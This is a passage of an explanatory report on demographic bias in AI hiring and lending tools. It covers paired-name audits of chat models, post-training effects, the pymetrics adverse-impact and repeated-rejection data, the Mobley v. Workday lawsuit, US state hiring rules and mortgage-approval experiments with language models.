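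The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. For each group they calculated the entropy of its jobs, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the group's hires in one class. Entropy is 2 if a group is spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if all its members have the same class of job. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy, so a higher number means more segregation. The main results, from 30 games per model and type of prompt, include these:

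| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest model in each family | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice does not score 0, because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly. The models seem to segregate the groups by repeating whatever worked. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, the model hires another Tufa doctor, and with a success rate of 90 per cent it seldom has a reason to try another group. Segregating the groups doesn't lower its score in the game, so nothing in the game corrects it. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, the reverse of the trend on benchmarks such as BBQ.

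Wu and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that the names themselves influenced the models. "Weki", for example, might resemble a word that the models associate with low-status work. If so, the same group should get the same jobs in every game. Instead, the assignments varied between games about as much as they did with human players. The models' average inconsistency score was 0.52, compared with 0.47 for people. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when answering directly. It scored 0.30, which means its assignments were more consistent, so the names, or the fixed order in which the prompt listed them, may have contributed to its very high index.

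Real applications contain more than the name of a group. A second game, about placing refugees in Canadian cities, used the names of very small ethnic groups. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and adding irrelevant details (hair colour and the shape of a tattoo) lowered it by 0.42. The invented-groups result is a warning about systems that make many decisions in a row and receive feedback on them. It does not apply to a recruiter who opens a new conversation for every vacancy. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore more or less.

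### Whether bias is only a data problem

People who call bias a data problem can point to Girrbach's correlations and to the early, lasting association with word co-occurrence that Yahia's group found. Wu and colleagues reply that language models are "not merely passive mirrors" of human biases. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "data". If preference judgements, the user's prompt and feedback on earlier decisions all count, then nearly every bias comes from data, and calling bias a data problem is true but doesn't help an investigator. If only the pretraining corpus counts, the invented groups are a clear counterexample.

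One of the Princeton and Chicago experiments shows why the causes are hard to separate. The researchers added a bonus for variety to the hiring game, and the bonus shrank each time a model chose a group it had already hired for that kind of job. Most models then spread the groups across jobs more evenly than random choice would. Their training data had not changed, so the earlier segregation depended on the goal as well as on what the models had learned. When an outcome needs both causes, it can't be divided into a share due to each.

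It is more useful to ask whether the output would have differed if only the training corpus had been different. The evidence makes this likely for what base models write about occupations. The evidence is much weaker for deployed products, because post-training, hidden instructions and earlier decisions come between the corpus and the output.

### What an assessor can conclude when the corpus is secret

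Someone assessing a commercial chatbot usually cannot count words in its corpus, test its checkpoints or retrain it, but the pattern of its outputs can still hint at the cause of a bias. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image generators, compares prompts with opposite meanings, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person". Suppose the reference share of white people is 30 per cent. If white people make up 80 per cent of a generator's images for "rich" and 70 per cent for "poor", they are overrepresented in both, which suggests that other groups were scarce in its training data. If the shares are 80 and 10 per cent, the generator has probably learned a stereotype.

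The benchmark turns such comparisons into a score from 0 (pure scarcity) to 100 (pure stereotype), with 50 for a balance of the two. Eight image generators scored between about 62 and 66. The score is a reasonable first diagnosis, but it does not measure the corpus, because post-training or software that rewrites prompts could produce either pattern. The score also depends on the reference share.

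If the developer publishes the model's weights but not its data, the assessor can run the same test on the base version, where one is available, and the post-trained version to see whether the bias was there before post-training. Looking inside the model is less conclusive. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They could read information about stereotypes most easily from the middle layers, but the layers that most influenced the answer were at the end, later by 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth. A stereotype that an assessor can detect inside a model may therefore have little effect on the model's decisions, and detecting it does not show which training stage introduced it.

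An assessor who has access only to the chatbot can still rule out some causes outside the model. In Yusuf's case, the assessor would repeat the paired test in new conversations, without the letting agent's earlier decisions or her remark that the landlord wants "settled" tenants. If the gap disappears, the assessor should restore the decisions and the remark one at a time to see which brings it back. If the gap remains, it comes from the chatbot as supplied, which includes its pretraining, its post-training and any instructions the provider has hidden from users.

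Public datasets can make one of these explanations more plausible. If names like Yusuf's often appear near descriptions of crowded homes in Common Crawl, a model trained on similar pages could have learned the connection. The assessor could then report that the chatbot treats the two names differently, that the agent's instructions are not the reason, and that the pretraining data is a plausible but unproven source of the difference. To learn more, the assessor would need the provider to give access to the corpus or run the retraining experiment itself.

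## Loss of opportunity: exclusion from jobs

An employer can test whether a chatbot excludes some groups from jobs, even without being able to trace the bias to its training data. Hiring is a good area to test because decades of field experiments with fictitious applicants show how human recruiters respond to names that can also be given to a chatbot.

### How a small gap becomes a rejection

Applicants and employers both use generative models in hiring. An applicant may ask a chatbot to write a CV. The employer's software may then use a language model to extract skills from it, summarise it for a recruiter, score it, rank it against others or decide who gets a phone interview. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, but that figure also includes older scoring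 systems.

Small gaps compound when applicants have to pass several steps. If women pass each of four steps at 94 per cent of the men's rate, each step satisfies the four-fifths rule. But women pass all four at only 78 per cent (0.94⁴) of the men's rate, which fails the rule.

Cut-offs can also turn a small difference in score into the loss of an opportunity. If having a woman's name lowers an applicant's score by two points and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75, a woman who would otherwise have scored 76 loses the interview. The outcome doesn't change for women who would have scored 90 or 50.

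### Callbacks from fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a paired test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level US job postings, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a first and last name typical of Black Americans and the other had a name typical of White Americans. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. The models always gave their most likely answer, so little of the difference within a pair can be random.

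GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. Its answer changed with the name in 1,396 pairs, and it chose the White-coded name in 953 of them, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance under McNemar's test. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 percentage points among 108 large US employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, and Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also favoured Black-coded names, by about 0.4 points, but those two gaps could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of models they tested. The other four models had no significant gap.

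The test for gender covered 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and ten of the other 12 favoured women. The gaps for five of the models, in percentage points, were:

| Model | By race | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White-coded names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black-coded names | 2.12 for women |
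| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black-coded names | 0.18 for women, possibly chance |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 for Black-coded names, not significant | 0.11 for men, not significant |

GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the most reassuring results of the five models. But the researchers tested it with reasoning switched off, and a recruiter might leave reasoning on.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, although only one model represents the older generation. The reversed gaps are also harmful, because a model that prefers Black or female candidates based on their names still treats people differently by race or sex. US law protects White and male applicants from this too.

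Many decisions can depend on an applicant's name even when the gap between groups is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 pairs (15 per cent). Its 3.01-point gap implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black-coded name and about 1,460 favoured the White-coded one, so applicants of both races would have lost interviews because of their names.

### What post-training adds

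Gao's group suggested that post-training caused the reversal but did not test this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, using candidate profiles that stated race, gender and disability directly instead of hinting at them with a name.

Across all 20 post-trained models in the study and 177 occupations, women were 13 per cent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. Black candidates had an 8 per cent advantage over White ones, and disabled candidates had a 6 per cent disadvantage. In the ten matched pairs, post-training raised the advantage of women from roughly 3 to 13 per cent and that of Black candidates from roughly 2 to 10 per cent, and increased the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3 to 8 per cent. The relative increases were large (396, 413 and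 152 per cent respectively) because the starting points were small.

The base models hardly responded to qualifications either, so they were barely making hiring decisions. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235 to 352 per cent. Much of the change in the demographic effects may therefore come from the models starting to use the information in the job application, although the effects of race and gender grew more than those of the qualifications.

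To explain why disabled candidates fared worse, Wang and colleagues examined the safety part of OLMo 3's post-training data. Disability appeared in 4.6 per cent of examples, gender in 5.8 and race in 5.1. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34 per cent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent rarer than for race. This fits the pattern in the hiring decisions, but a correlation across three groups in one developer's data is weak evidence that the data caused it. Retraining the model with more such examples about disability would test this properly.

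Post-training also introduced a penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates whose profiles lacked work experience, lowering their relative chances by roughly 5 to 7 per cent. An audit that uses only candidates with full careers would miss this penalty, which would affect new graduates and people returning to work.

The models penalised disability less than human employers did. In past field experiments, disabled applicants got 41 per cent fewer positive responses than others, and Black applicants got 32 per cent fewer than White ones. The comparison is loose because the employers were answering fictitious applications for real vacancies, while the models judged profiles that were built from labour statistics and stated race and disability outright. Still, anyone who objects to a model's 6 per cent penalty for disability has to consider how the employer would treat disabled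 applicants without the model.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

In a study published in *PNAS* and publicised by Bocconi University in November 2026, six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt, and models then evaluated the résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81 per cent of the time after the researchers had removed direct references to it. Guessing would give about 50 per cent if the two genders were equally common. Deleting the name from a chatbot-written CV may therefore leave many proxies for gender in the wording.

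The average gap in screening scores between women and men was close to zero. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explained that the models gave lower scores to whichever sex was the minority in an occupation, so the effects on women and men cancelled out. In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was only about 2.7 per cent. But where women hold fewer than a tenth of the jobs, a female candidate's chance of passing the first filter was 4.8 percentage points lower.

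An audit that pools many jobs can therefore hide bias in particular jobs, so an engineering company needs to test engineering jobs. Gao's group averaged over all its entry-level postings, so GPT-5.4-mini could favour men for some jobs and women for others and still show an average gender gap near zero. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who tested CV screening in Mexico, also link the gaps to whether people see a job as male or female.

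### Summaries that change with the name

A model can influence a hiring decision even when it only summarises résumés for the person who decides. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 1,073 invented résumés for real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the candidate suited the job. The researchers ran each request twice to see how much the text varied when the name stayed the same, and collected 982,656 summaries.

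On average, the name made almost no difference. The groups' summaries differed in length by less than one word, and their average tone differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts also stayed largely the same. Most of the variation was in the fourth sentence, and it was concentrated in a few résumés that got noticeably different assessments under different names, while the rest hardly changed. The effect was strongest in the three open-weight models.

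In a simulation, a language model then made hiring judgements from the summaries. The name-dependent wording made its decisions unstable but did not consistently harm one group. An ordinary audit can miss this instability. If 60 of 1,000 pairs change in favour of one group and 60 in favour of the other, McNemar's test detects no difference between the groups, although the decision depended on the name in 120 pairs. Those applicants have good reason to complain of arbitrary treatment, even if they would struggle to prove discrimination against their group.

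All four models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may write more consistent summaries. The method would work on them too.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of systems. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close they are to a job description. Unlike chat models, they do not converse or follow a hiring manager's instructions. According to the recruitment-software company Pin, the models favoured White-associated names in 85.1 per cent of the race tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. An erratum of August 2026 traces the reported preference for male names to a bug in the code, though people still cite the study as evidence that AI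 prefers White men. The result for race remains, and an employer whose software searches résumés this way can't rely on the better results of chat models.

The task also affects how much bias a test detects. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a male and one with a female first name, and then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models favoured the female-named candidate, and many also preferred whichever CV came first. The models Gao tested could answer "yes" to both candidates, so a slight preference was less likely to show.

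Researchers also signal group membership in different ways. Some use names, which are an uncertain clue to race, while others state "Black" or "disabled" in the profile. An explicit statement may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In the *PNAS* study, the results depended partly on whether a name or an explicit statement indicated the candidate's gender.

Several audits have found very little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran detected no significant demographic gap in hiring, and Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in four models, even with Indian surnames associated with protected castes. Other researchers have found that models shortlist dominant-caste names more often, so the Indian evidence is mixed too. Across these audits, recent chat models seldom show the old preference for White men. One audit, described in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, found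 higher ratings for women and people of colour. The safest assumption for a buyer is that the direction of any bias is unknown until someone has tested the configured system.

### Adverse impact in a deployed system

Those audits were experiments and did not affect anyone's job. The best evidence about real applications comes from an older scoring system. Bommasani's group obtained records from pymetrics, whose software assessed job applicants by how they played online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The software was not a generative model and did not read CVs.

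For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. About 42 per cent of applications scored lower, and employers usually rejected them.

With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black ones. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how pooling can hide a problem. With invented numbers and 1,000 applicants from each group for each job, it could look like this:

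| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 | 600 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1,100 | 1,050 | 0.95 |

The total does not show that the finance job fails the rule. Better odds at the warehouse do not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

When Bommasani's group analysed each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 per cent against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants, respectively. The Stanford summary mistakenly gives these two figures as shares of applicants. The share who applied to at least one such position was 30.7 per cent for Black applicants and 18.5 per cent for Asian applicants.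 If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

The researchers corrected for testing hundreds of positions, so no more than about 5 per cent of the positions they flagged should be false alarms. They probably missed some positions that should have been flagged, because about 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race and the analysis left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had done so.

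The study shows that removing names is not enough to prevent adverse impact. The games contained no obvious sign of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Adverse impact is not in itself illegal, however. The data also do not support the summary's claim that such tools "increase racial bias", because nobody knows whom these employers would have rejected without the software.

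### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor to screen applicants, the same person may be rejected by all of them. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If applicants had been rejected independently at a rate of 42 per cent for each position, the figure would be about 3 per cent (0.42⁴). Bommasani's group made this comparison using each position's own rejection rate and found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten.

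Part of the reason is that the software stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect nearly a year of applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so anyone who applied to two employers using the same model got the same score from both.

The shared vendor may not have caused the excess, because independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the field experiment at 108 large employers, where repeated rejection matched the level expected by chance. But the economists who ran that experiment had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so even good recruiters would have had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the shared vendor from that of real differences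 between applicants, which the researchers acknowledge they could not measure.

Their simulation better shows how complete the exclusion was. They had pymetrics score 939 of its applicants with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52, so nobody was excluded from the whole market. But people apply to a limited range of jobs, and within a realistic range an applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing every time to below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

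Some philosophers doubt that repeated rejection is a distinct harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, equally many people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm, because once the top candidates have taken jobs, the remaining employers move down the same list. This is a good answer to the claim that a shared algorithm destroys jobs, but it is less persuasive about who goes without one. A pass mark does not move down when stronger candidates leave, so someone just below it can stay there for the whole 330 days. Spreading the same number of rejections over more people would spare some people long unemployment, which harms their health and their later chances of an interview.

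The records end before chatbots became common in recruitment, and nobody has measured repeated rejection in the same way for language models. It could happen with them too, because many recruitment products run on the models of a few developers.

### Whether human reviewers correct the software

In a 2025 résumé-screening experiment cited by Roy and colleagues, biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them, who could in principle have caught the bias. Bommasani's group reports that the wider research is divided. In some studies, employers who followed an algorithm found better or less conventional candidates. In another study, at a large company, people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people who decided without them.

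Letting recruiters overrule the software more often would not necessarily help. Roy's group also cites research in which people hired against a job test's recommendation tended to leave sooner. Whether an override helps depends on whether the recruiter knows something the software does not.

A large number of applications limits how much a reviewer can correct. The average pymetrics position attracted 2,404 applications. At one minute each, reading them all would take 40 hours, so recruiters mostly look at the recommended ones. They can remove a weak candidate from the shortlist but cannot add a good one whose application they never see. Recruiters have more room to correct the ranking when there are fewer applications. In one study, they shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking between 18 and 31 per cent of the time.

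Reading the model's stated reasons is not a dependable check either, because Roy and colleagues found that they often diverged from its decisions. An employer who relies on human review should test it, for example by giving recruiters the same applications with and without recommendations, making some of the recommendations deliberately wrong, and counting how many of those the recruiters reverse.

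### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US lawsuit depends partly on whether the software or the recruiter makes the decision. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruitment software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. He and the other plaintiffs say its screening tools discriminated against them. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* lists the early claims as disparate impact based on race, disability and age.

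Workday first argued that it was not the applicants' employer. The judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. This is the most important ruling so far for software vendors because it means applicants may be able to sue the company that built the tool. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join.

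In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view in other cases. The judge disagreed, and on 6 July refused to let Workday appeal early, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Claims under California law also survived in June.

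More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up this group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Members of the group must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features, and the company says there is no evidence that most of them were. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

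Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejections or no reply from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Without rejection rates for similar jobs, this comparison shows only that people get rejected with and without the software. The court has not ruled on these arguments or found that the software discriminated, and will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. The disputed features match and rank applications, so even a verdict against Workday would not show that chatbots discriminate.

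### US rules on automated hiring

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, but a state audit in December 2025 found weaknesses in enforcement. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. Bommasani's group also criticizes the official guidance because its example calculation pools a vendor's data from several employers, the same method that made the pymetrics results look acceptable.

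State laws differ in what they ask of employers:

- Illinois has since 1 January 2026 barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for such decisions.
- California's regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court can take into account whether the employer tested for bias.
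- Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but in 2025 postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Employers there should check which version and date apply before relying on a summary of the original law.
- Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, citing its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it has since deleted.

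The order did not repeal Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. But without the agency's investigators, they have to get the evidence through the courts. A rejected applicant usually does not know whether software scored the application, let alone how it scored the other applicants.

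## Economic loss: credit, prices and pay

Evidence is better for credit than for the other kinds of economic loss because lenders in the United States must disclose information about their decisions. They must give refused borrowers the main reasons on request, whereas a rejected job applicant may never learn why. Mortgage lenders must also report their decisions to the government, so researchers can compare refusals by race.

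Scoring models and language models can both lead to unequal credit, but for different reasons. A scoring model learns from a lender's past loans and inherits any gaps in that data. A language model that assesses an application has usually seen none of those loans and relies on associations learned from general text.

### What a scoring model learns from past loans

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Applicants it refused have no repayment record, so they are missing from the data on which it trains its next model. In an invented example, a bank has records for two groups:

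| | Established customers | Neglected group |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans made | 900 | 50 |
| Defaults on those loans | 54 | 5 |
| Default rate in the records | 6% | 10% |
| Default rate if everyone had received a loan | 6% | 6% |

The two groups are equally risky. But with only 50 loans and a true default rate of 6 per cent, five or more defaults will occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. If the bank refuses anyone whose risk its new model puts above 8 per cent, it will accept the established customers and refuse the neglected group. It then makes no more loans to that group, so it never discovers the mistake. If only one of the 50 had defaulted, the bank would have underestimated the group's risk, but it would have lent freely and soon learned the true rate.

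The 50 borrowers may also be unusual. If the bank's clerks lent only to people with a wealthy guarantor, the bank can learn little about everyone else from those loans.

Deleting race from the records does not prevent discrimination, because postcode can act as a proxy for race. A model that gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes can reproduce redlining even if nobody chose those areas for exclusion.

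More accurate prediction can also widen the gap between groups. Gao and colleagues summarise the main study, a 2022 paper by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther, which found that machine learning improved predictions in credit markets but increased racial disparities because some groups gained more from the improvement than others.

A credit model can create a racial gap in interest rates without any prejudice. Suppose an older model gives 100 white and 100 Black borrowers the same estimated risk of 6 per cent, and all of them pay the same interest. A newer model uses more detail and splits them into two classes, with estimated risks of 4 and 8 per cent. If 60 of the white borrowers and 40 of the Black borrowers fall into the safer class, the average estimated risk is 5.6 per cent for white borrowers and 6.4 per cent for Black borrowers. The newer model doesn't use race, and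 its estimates may be better for both groups, but Black borrowers now pay more interest on average than white borrowers.

Researchers dispute how much of the real gap comes from lenders' decisions. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, cite government figures showing that in 2023 lenders refused 16.6 per cent of Black applicants for a standard home-purchase loan and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the difference in refusals to risk factors such as credit scores and debt. It leaves one to two percentage points unexplained and suggests that risks missing from the data account for some of that. But this method takes credit scores as given, so if missing records have distorted the scores, controlling for the scores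 hides that part of the harm.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting, in which software assesses the loan, with smaller racial gaps in access to mortgages but slightly larger gaps in their cost.

### The mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) began the fullest test of language models in lending with *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, each stating a different combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). Income, debts, property value, state and all other details stayed the same. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo one version at a time and asked it to recommend approval or refusal and to choose one of 15 interest rates between 3 and 10 per cent.

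The model recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for identical white ones, and its interest rates for them were 0.35 points higher. To put this in context, the researchers calculated how large a difference in credit score would have the same effect:

offset = (effect of race / effect of one standard deviation in credit score) × standard deviation

A one-standard-deviation rise in credit score (61 points) increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points. The offset is therefore 8.5 / 4.3 × 61, or about 120 points. For interest rates it is about 30 points. The 120-point figure is only a rough average, because approvals depended much more on credit scores for Black applicants. A 61-point rise increased their approvals by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for white applicants.

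The racial gap was widest for applicants with weak credit. At a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and the recommended interest rate was 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Most also approved them less often, but GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 showed no gap in approvals, and the smaller Llama 3 approved everyone. On average across the models, Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher to be approved equally often and 24 points higher to receive the same interest rate. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74 per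 cent of the Black ones. It sometimes explained that race should play no part in lending, but a lender relying on it would still serve Black applicants worse.

A real lender is unlikely to type an applicant's race into a prompt, so the researchers also tried names and cities. They then returned to stated race and told the model to "use no bias". The results for GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Information in the prompt | Approval gap | Interest-rate gap |
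|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Typically Black or white name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with many or few Black residents | Not significant | 0.06 points |
| Race stated, with "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 points |

An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest-rate gap.

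The model might have been using race as a proxy for credit risk. To check, the researchers matched 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' real credit scores and later payments. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in slides on the same experiment, report that after controlling for credit quality, the model's rates showed no significant racial gap when the prompt omitted race. When the prompt included race, the rates for Black borrowers were 0.43 percentage points higher than those for comparable white borrowers. Black and white borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often, but this comparison is weak because the estimated difference of about one percentage point has a margin of error of roughly eight points. Like a bank's own records, the sample also excludes anyone whom a lender had refused.

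### Tests on other models

All eight of those models are now old. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) found racial gaps in five open-weight models of similar age. The prompt contained little more than a credit score and the word "Black" or "white". One of the five, Mistral 7B, was more confident about approving Black applicants with poor credit but recommended higher interest rates for them. In an audit that checked only approvals, the model would have appeared to favour them.

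In newer models the bias has mostly reversed direction. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), 18 models rated applicants for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicants had identical finances but differed in stated race, sex, age, citizenship and education. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones, women 0.53 points higher than men, and people with a degree 1.54 points higher than those without. Fourteen models favoured Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 was among those that rated them lower. Differences this small would affect only applicants near an approval cut-off.

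*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested loan approvals instead of ratings, using seven models and 2,500 synthetic applications. It looked for factors that changed a model's decision but seldom appeared in its stated reasons. Five models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6 points, and QwQ-32B by about 2. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two of these also favoured a formal tone, with effects of 2 to 5 points. Neither proficiency in English nor a formal tone shows whether someone can repay a loan, and a preference for formal English can disadvantage immigrants and people with little schooling even when race and sex make no difference.

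Other models show no gap in their answers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a typically Black or white name, and the model approved both groups equally often. It still held information about race in its internal states, and artificially strengthening that information flipped decisions. The researchers could also make the model consistently biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters. A lender that adapts a model should therefore test the adapted version, even if the original showed no gap.

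The largest recent gaps appear when researchers change the applicant's neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real loan applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They showed each application to four small open-weight models twice, once with the area's own income level and minority share and once with those of a mostly white area in the same city region with a similar relative income. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7 per cent of the applications from Hispanic areas, but only 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they carried the figures for white areas. The average gap across five states and three groups was 12.0 percentage points for this model, 8.8 for a version of Llama trained for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

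Mistral's refusal rates were nearly equal, but the reasons it gave differed. When it refused both versions of a New York application, it cited "other" in 51.3 per cent of cases for Hispanic areas and 7.7 per cent for white areas. Applicants cannot correct or dispute a reason like that. The finance-trained Llama cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the applications contained none.

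This study also suggests that instructions are an unreliable remedy. Reminding Qwen to obey fair-lending law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama 3.1's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly increased Qwen's. The phrase that closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap may therefore have no effect on another model's gap, or may widen it.

The design probably exaggerates the danger, because the prompt stated each area's minority percentage and left out credit scores, leaving the models little other information to use. The researchers also used a prompt format that most of the models had not been trained on. They tested only small, older models, so their results do not show whether post-training has made newer commercial models ignore neighbourhoods as well as names.

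### How far lenders let generative models decide

Cook and Kazinnik call their own set-up a worst case and acknowledge that letting a language model make lending decisions directly is not standard practice. Tripathy and Buckmann give a technical reason for this. Language models usually predict less well than established methods from tables of financial data. They are better at extracting facts from documents, which a conventional scoring model can then use.

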